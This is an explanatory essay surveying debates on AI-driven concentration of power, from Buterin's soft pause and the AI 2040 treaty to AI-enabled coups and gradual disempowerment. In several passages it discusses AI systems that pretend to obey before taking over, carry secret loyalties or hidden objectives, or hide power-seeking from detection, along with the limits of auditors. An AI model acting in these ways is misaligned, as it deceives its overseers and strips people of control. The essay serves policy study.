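If liability proved too weak, he would support having the ability to impose a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Each industrial AI machine would contain a chip that lets it keep running only if it receives a signature every week from each of three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could switch off a rival's data centres and exempt their own. The scheme would not cover consumer devices.

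Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them could halt the world's industrial AI by refusing. That is a lot of power for an institution, but it can only be used to stop everyone at once. Buterin contrasted his scheme with a plan by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the United States would race to a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to accept limits. Buterin thought this plan combined the dangers of a race with those of centralisation. He also regarded his own scheme as a stopgap, since a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today.

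### One project or several

Governments could also centralise AI without a treaty, by merging competing companies into a single national or Western project. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) compared such a project to the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner power over everyone and corrupts whoever uses it. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that a single project might be inevitable or even the best option.

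Cotton-Barratt argued that power can corrupt people who are not wicked. Most people have both good and selfish desires, and others reward them for acting on the good ones and punish them for acting on the selfish ones. Someone with enough power no longer depends on those rewards. Their subordinates stop bringing them bad news, and ambitious people try to join their organisation or take it over. Cotton-Barratt thought concentrated power was a problem even if the rulers stayed kind, because everyone else would live at their mercy.

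He expected several projects to behave better than one. They would have to compete for customers, which would put strong AI into more hands, and they could punish a project that behaved badly, but they might collude. A single project could instead train the best models and license them to many companies, but then someone would still control the licences.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighed the case for and against merging the Western projects by looking at three effects of a merger.

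A merger would end the rivalry between Western companies, but it would also remove some useful pressure, since companies sometimes compete to look safer and examine each other's systems. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooled computing power might give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause, but China might respond by merging its own projects. A national effort justified by the need to beat China would also be politically awkward to stop.

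A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could draw on government protection, but it would also be a more tempting target for thieves. If it grew large enough, it would have more staff and buildings to guard than the separate companies combined.

A single project would more clearly concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor to expose its misconduct, would have less reason to sell its best models, and would work more closely with the US government. Lawmakers could give it internal checks, but later leaders could abandon them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep serving customers to survive.

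Forethought's best guess was that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but it stressed how uncertain this was. The least certain part is how China would react. A reader who thinks a merger would greatly lengthen the American lead, and that the lead would be used for safety work, could accept the rest of the analysis and still conclude that centralising is probably net good.

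### The case for restricting access

*Proliferation*, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to many actors, was one consideration among several for Forethought. For some critics of pluralism it settles the question. One LessWrong commenter set out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will make weapons of mass killing cheap to design and build. Price is no guide to harm, since a nuclear weapon costs far more than an engineered germ that could kill many more people.
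2. For some of these weapons, attack will be easier than defence. Defenders must have an answer to all of them, while an attacker needs only one that works.
3. Deterrence will fail once many actors have such weapons, because some will be terrorists or AIs with hostile goals, and others will miscalculate.
4. Controlling the ingredients will not be enough. Watching every laboratory on Earth might take more policing than restricting the AI.
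5. Somebody must therefore keep the most powerful models out of most people's hands, and must be stronger than anyone who tries to build one without permission.

Nobody can recall a model once copies are in circulation. Even people who are optimistic about defence would therefore want to restrict a dangerous model until the defences are in place, and until then only a few actors would have it.

The aim of d/acc is to make the argument's second premise false. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that one field can favour attackers without making the whole world do so. Cannon made castles useless, but it isn't clear that they made warfare as a whole easier for attackers. This historical comparison is little help in answering a reader who asked how strong computer security could make up for weak protection against an engineered plague. Good air filters would reduce the danger, but the argument still holds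 if even one weapon can get past them.

Pluralists have a better answer to the argument's last step, because keeping a model out of general circulation does not mean that whoever guards it should decide what it is for. The commenter who made the argument agreed, and suggested that a legislature might vote on the AI's priorities or that the AI might consult digital representatives of the voters. Buterin's three signatures offer another way to separate guarding from deciding, since the bodies that can stop the machines cannot tell them what to do. He also argued that the centre can itself be the source of danger, citing government-funded research on making viruses more dangerous, which he thought may have caused the Covid pandemic.

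Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) accepted that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons, but objected that restricting access for safety's sake was letting a handful of private companies decide who may work on the best models. He proposed a shared research institution with enough money to compete with them, rather than openness at any cost. This would give more people access, but someone would still have to decide who gets it.

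### Whether rivals would stay restrained

Another argument on LessWrong reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning weapons. If many AIs share power and most use some of their resources to look after humans, those that use less have more left for competition and slowly gain a larger share of power. A rule that each must support 100,000 people would only lead them to do it with as few resources as possible. Competition pushes AIs to use whatever the rules leave open to gain power, and hiding this takes fewer resources than detecting it. On this view, a world without a singleton ends badly even if no AI attacks anyone. The argument extends Bostrom's worry about evolutionary competition and overlaps with the later idea of gradual disempowerment.

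One reply is that societies have restrained profitable technology before. When the Montreal Protocol set deadlines for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, substitutes were not yet commercially ready, and companies then developed them. The comparison is limited because those chemicals offered far less wealth and military strength than AI does.

According to this argument, the strongest powers need some way to agree on limits and punish whoever breaks them. A single ruler could provide this, but so could a treaty among rivals.

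### AI 2040 as a test case

The most detailed proposal for such a treaty appeared in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes what they think governments should do, not what they expect to happen. In its recommendation, called Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) listed spreading power across more companies and countries among *AI 2040*'s aims.

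In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) explained how the deal could work between governments that do not trust each other. Few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two countries would take joint control of new supplies. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. This would find an estimated 98.5 per cent of them. A government that secretly trained an AI on the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason the plan does not include a longer pause.

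Companies keep building AI under a capability limit that both countries raise together. They must also publish their research, a rule called total research transparency. Nobody gains much by racing for a breakthrough they can't keep secret, and outside experts can see when a method looks dangerous. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this with weaker schemes, including one in which auditors work inside sealed data centres and everyone else has to trust them.

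The plan spreads knowledge but bans new advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One LessWrong reader thought even the knowledge was too dangerous to spread, because researchers might publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion answered that if only the US and Chinese governments knew the method, each could use it in secret, which would undermine the basis of the deal.

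The deal relies on the threat of *mutually assured compute destruction*. Each country places data centres where the other can destroy them, for instance Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Either side can destroy the other's AI industry if it accepts losing its own. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objected that this could tempt a government to strike first or act on a false alarm, because data centres, unlike hidden nuclear missiles, would not survive an attack.

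The plan also limits private use. According to the LessWrong critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, only computers equal to 100,000 H100s worldwide (the H100 is a standard AI chip) would come with a guarantee that nobody stores users' conversations. Computers equal to 100 million H100s would have a weaker guarantee, and up to 100 billion, about a million times the fully private amount, could run with no such guarantee.

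### Who would control the controllers

The critic first objected that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it but Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents shout at each other until they agree. The critic compared this unfavourably with the World Trade Organization, whose rules are meant to keep disputes from being decided by strength. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear alarm, because radar can detect missiles, whereas this deal would rely on a panel of experts who often disagree. A country less dependent on AI chips might also trigger the destruction for its own advantage.

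Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to specify and would welcome a better proposal. He thought openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise the rest. That may be true, but two governments are unlikely to make their economies vulnerable to each other before they know how they would settle disputes.

The critic also objected to the surveillance the plan would make possible. Inspectors would have physical access to most AI use, in a world where people rely on AI to run businesses and political campaigns. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the technology writer Ramez Naam said the plan violated at least the spirit of the US constitution's protections for speech and against searches. Mowshowitz answered that democracies already accept many intrusive rules, and that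 Naam's real disagreement was about whether superintelligence is coming.

Kokotajlo argued that every alternative to Plan A except a complete shutdown would make surveillance worse, because Plan A leaves more companies and countries with strong AI and lets the public see how they train it. He added that the plan would still work reasonably well without its ban on open-weight models and with much more private use. In the same discussion, a reader predicted that lifting the ban would let terrorists engineer pandemics. Someone replying on the scenario's behalf conceded that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that the d/acc defences the plan builds in the early 2030s would prevent the worst. If so, the need for the ban depends on how well those defences work.

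Another LessWrong commenter thought improving the details would not help, because for any Plan X that controls AI without concentrating power, there is a Plan X* that is identical except that the governments carrying it out keep the power. Those governments would always do better to choose X*. For example, China and the United States have strong reasons to check each other's data centres, but neither has much reason to insist that the other protect its citizens' privacy, so both can drop the privacy rules and keep the inspections. The commenter concluded that only a shutdown could avoid this problem.

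The answer in the thread was that concentration comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them democratic, are far less dangerous than one dictator. That is a fair reason to prefer Plan A to a single winner, but it does not explain why the safeguards for citizens would last. A shutdown would need inspectors, who would face similar temptations.

Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project had paid to criticise the scenario, expected AI to make leaders fear threats at home before it decided any contest abroad. American parties would fear each other's use of it, and the Chinese leadership would worry about its own population. He thought a treaty that grew out of existing national laws would be sturdier than one imposed from the top, which could easily become a way of consolidating power at home. Mowshowitz defended the focus on China, arguing that officials in Washington already think in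 those terms.

Kokotajlo was saddened that critics assumed he and his co-authors wanted to concentrate power to stop misaligned AI. He said the stereotype "has some basis in reality", because various past proposals from AI safety people basically fit it, and he thought the current plans of Anthropic and OpenAI fit it too, or were worse. But he insisted that he and his co-authors cared about the problem of concentrated power and had thought hard about preventing it.

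In the plan's favour, Buterin noted that destroying everyone's computing power is less open to abuse than a switch that lets its owner spare friends and disable enemies. But he was unsure whether superintelligence was near enough to justify the plan's drawbacks. He suggested that both camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, since AI developers had already pressed on despite several warning signs that people once considered obvious.

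## AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment

Critics of *AI 2040* worried at least as much about the governments that would run the plan as about the AI systems. This worry was old, as Bostrom's remarks on inequality show, but researchers did not work it out in detail until early 2025. They described two dangers besides the familiar one of an AI taking power for itself. In an *AI-enabled coup*, one person or a small group seizes power using advanced AI in place of human supporters. In *gradual disempowerment*, AI replaces the human work on which economies, states and cultures depend, and people slowly lose influence even though nobody seizes power.

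### One president, three outcomes

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a scenario in which a popular president orders AI systems into every part of the executive branch. The president tells the systems to put presidential directives first and allows only minimal checks on whether those directives are legal. Officials resign and newspapers object, but the courts give way under pressure.

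If the president goes on to spy on opponents, prosecute them selectively and dissolve the legislature, this is a coup. If the AI systems were only pretending to obey, the result is an AI takeover, though the president may rule for a while first. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if the president does none of this and leaves office on time. Later presidents keep the systems because they are cheaper and faster than officials. Ministers sign what the systems recommend because nobody has time to check it, and most tax revenue comes from AI companies. Elections continue but have less and less effect.

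The original decision is the same in each case, so an observer could not tell from it which outcome would follow. The remedies differ, however, because alignment research helps against an AI takeover but can also produce what a coup plotter needs, an AI that reliably does what its master wants. The categories also overlap. Hadshar concedes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that there is no clear line between humans gaining power and AI systems gaining it, and that many scenarios involve both.

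### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, leak or strike. In mature democracies, soldiers rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought argues that if AI could do all these jobs, someone trying to seize power would not need to persuade anybody.

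More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with very small forces. Hadshar notes that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and that only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces can win when everyone else hesitates because they fear bloodshed or think the outcome is settled. A country could therefore be at risk of an AI-enabled coup long before it had automated most of its army.

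Forethought identifies three risk factors. *Singular loyalty* means that an AI workforce openly obeys one leader, as in the president's case. This can happen without a conspiracy. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want military AI to follow orders, and developers might train a system to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first. That is hard to settle because, in a constitutional crisis, authorities disagree about what the law is, and an army would have little use for a system that refused every legally doubtful order.

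An AI with a *secret loyalty* would appear to serve its owner while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, because a company that has handed its research over to AI has few employees left to notice. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but in early 2025 those objectives were crude and easy to find. Detection methods will improve, but auditors may not get enough access to use them, or may have much weaker AI than the company they inspect.

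*Exclusive access* means that a few people have better AI for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons research than anyone else can get. Rising costs and government mergers could reduce the number of leading developers, and the first developer to automate its own research could pull far ahead. Inside a company, safety rules might keep ordinary staff from using the strongest models while the chief executive demands an exemption.

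Forethought estimates that if AI systems match the efficiency of the human brain by 2030, a company could run one to ten billion copies of them. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times the hours of a human employee, so the company would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. The efficiency assumption is speculative, but the argument holds even if the figure is a thousand times too high, because a few million expert workers who never refuse an order would still be an extraordinary resource.

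Company leaders, heads of state and military officials are best placed to use AI to seize power, and they might not need robot soldiers to do it. Governments often have legal powers they cannot fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce every minor rule against opponents and overlook the same offences by supporters.

### Safeguards against a coup

Most of the proposed safeguards are meant to restore the refusals that automation takes away. Developers would train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI systems. No single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armed forces would buy systems from several independent developers. Auditors would examine models and their training data, and security measures would have to work even against a company's own executives.

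Forethought also wants developers to share powerful capabilities, but to limit who gets some of them. Strategy tools could usually go to the public, hacking tools would go first to people defending critical systems, and several government bodies would oversee weapons research. This is a compromise between releasing everything and appointing a single guardian, which some opponents of proliferation favour.

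A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought answers that most potential plotters will act only if an easy chance arises, and that a government cannot rewrite an AI supplier's terms of service on its own. It adds that powerful people all have reason to accept limits now if they don't know which of them will come out on top. That argument is weakest for those who matter most, the companies or governments with a clear lead, because they have a good idea of who will come out on top. Some safeguards also shift the risk from one group to another. Hadshar warns that stronger government oversight could make a coup by a company harder but a coup by officials easier.

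### The case against developing AGI in secret

Outsiders can use these safeguards only if they know what a company has built. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually announced a major new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected a longer delay for AGI, because its developers would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown. He argued that this secrecy would leave a few dozen people to judge whether the system was safe. If they were wrong, the world could lose control to AI, and even if the system was aligned, a tiny group would hold unprecedented power.

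Kokotajlo expected that group to include the White House. A company that hid AGI from the president would risk being shut down if an employee spoke out, but a president who already shared the secret would regard the employee as a traitor.

He had changed his mind about openness. "I didn't take concentration of power seriously enough as a problem," he wrote. He had believed that publicity would intensify the race and that the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first. He now thought rivals would race almost as hard anyway. He also expected China to find out by spying, just as the Soviet Union had learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. And he thought good people would be tempted to abuse their position, for instance if they feared that giving up power would lead to their prosecution for risks they had taken.

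Kokotajlo proposed that companies report what their best internal systems could do, publish their arguments that those systems were safe, and let employees criticise the arguments in public. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access, but he did not propose publishing the models themselves. He conceded that the same small group would still make the decisions. A LessWrong commenter thought this defeated the proposal, because whoever chooses a superintelligence's goals holds the power however well informed the public is, and no existing procedure lets humanity choose those goals together. That objection is too strong, since legislatures and courts can restrain a company when they know what it is doing, but publicity helps only while some institution is able and willing to act on it.

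### How people could lose influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and cooperation, so they do worse when they treat people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

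"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with the economy. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because buyers earn money from their own work. If AI did the work, wages would no longer let people influence what the economy produces. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. In the milder outcome, people would remain rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities.

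Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read and watch, a harmful ideology could spread without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early sign in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This did little harm, but it shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass between AI systems without anyone intending it.

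States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this has given them reasons to educate people and grant them rights. A state that is funded by taxes from AI companies and polices its streets with machines has fewer such reasons. It may also be able to predict and prevent protests.

Losses in one area then speed up losses in the others. A company that grows rich through automation can lobby against limits on it and pay for publicity that makes the company popular. Attempts to fix this can also backfire. If the government taxes AI companies and pays an income to people without jobs, those people rely on a state that no longer needs them.

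Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, restricting its autonomy in some areas, taxing its earnings, and building AI delegates that represent individual people. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Any limit that costs money gives companies a reason to evade it, and a country that adopts strict limits alone may fall behind others.

### AI as a resource curse

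Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. Governments that depend on oil revenue have less reason to invest in their citizens, and many such countries have poorer populations than their wealth would suggest. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken this incentive more than oil does, because an oil state still needs some workers and will eventually run out of oil.

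Drago and Laine's own examples show that the incentive is not the only factor. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research that credits the welfare states of Oman and its neighbours to credible threats of revolt, and they fear that AI surveillance and drones would make revolt hopeless. Norway has shared its oil wealth well, but it already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it found oil. If the comparison holds, a country's institutions at the time AI arrives will matter a great deal.

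Drago and Laine expect owners and officials to stay in charge, at least for a while, as everyone else loses bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the people at the top may lose control. Drago and Laine's warning sign that the intelligence curse is taking hold is that taxes on AI companies come to supply as large a share of government revenue as oil does in Norway (about 30 per cent) or Saudi Arabia (about 75 per cent). In 2022, all corporate taxes together supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country.

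Their remedies resemble Buterin's. They want better defences against AI catastrophes, partly to remove the fears that lead people to call for central control. They also want AI that helps workers more than it replaces them, and stronger democratic institutions. They reject the hope that one well-meaning actor could win and then take care of everyone, because nobody could correct that actor or a corrupt successor.

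### Would anyone still be in charge?

The LessWrong critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans will presumably still own things. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and if the systems do earn wages, governments could tax them. Most people might lose influence under this argument, but the owners would not. The post estimates that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

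Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so more would depend on the state staying on people's side. Formal ownership can also stop giving the owner control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, as its predecessors did in the thirteenth century, but the king now has little say over how much it collects or how the money is spent. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power smoothly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a quiet loss of power. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that powerful people would fail to notice the loss.

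The critic also asked why presidents and company heads would not consult truthful AI advisers, learn that they were heading for disaster, and agree to stop, since there are few of them and AI could help them negotiate. Kulveit responded by asking whom the government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, the state's human leaders may end up approving whatever the AI proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship. Others doubted that good advice would be enough, since governments have had detailed warnings about climate change for decades and have still done too little.

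The critic expected people with money to avoid cultural content that harms them. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. He pointed to anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, that influence what Elon Musk thinks.

If the process is gradual, people may be able to study it as it happens and respond later with better tools, so the critic would leave most of the work until then. Waiting works only if people keep enough power to respond, and the paper's central claim is that they might not. The process might also stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts assume AI will keep progressing while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or political upheaval could cut off the investment and electricity that AI needs well before people lost control.

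The objections weaken the claim that everyone will lose power more than the claim that most people will. Many of the critics expect a narrow elite to keep power. In that case, gradual disempowerment would have much the same result as a coup, without anyone plotting it.

### How the concern became established

80,000 Hours published Hadshar's profile of AI-enabled power concentration in April 2025 and revised it that December. The organisation gave the problem its highest priority rating. It still ranks power-seeking AI systems as its top problem, but now lists concentrated human power among the world's most pressing problems. It knew of only a few dozen people working on the risk and, as of September 2025, one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

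Hadshar considers arguments in favor of concentrated power. She notes that a single AI developer would face no race, and that a single dominant country would have no great rival to fight. But she argues that regulation and treaties can also reduce the dangers of racing and war, and that the struggle to become the one winner could make them worse. Another argument is that rulers who felt completely secure might have less reason to repress anyone and might share enormous wealth. Hadshar grants that this is possible, but she thinks that people who seize power are likely to have other bad traits and that nothing would hold well-meaning rulers to their intentions.

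She also accepts that power may stay dispersed without special effort, for example if automated research speeds progress only a little, and that the forces behind concentration may be too strong to stop. She worries more that work on the problem could publicize it, giving ambitious people ideas or starting a scramble for power. For that reason, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. This advice is unusually cautious for a top-priority problem and reflects how few proven remedies exist.

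In an October 2025 essay, William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought who helped found effective altruism, urged the movement to help society through the transition to advanced AI. He counted coups and threats to democracy among the neglected parts of that task.

### Checks inside AI companies

AI companies have started to build some checks of their own. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures of power have traditionally needed. Yet few people control Anthropic. According to its October 2026 filing to go public, its seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the board, where a separate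 trust elects the majority. Outsiders can now examine AI companies more closely. That same month, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though both Anthropic and OpenAI can require some redactions. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in July 2026 that a model's good character cannot replace democratic checks. Forethought's analysis supports him, because a company that can train a model to refuse illegitimate orders can also train a later model to follow them.
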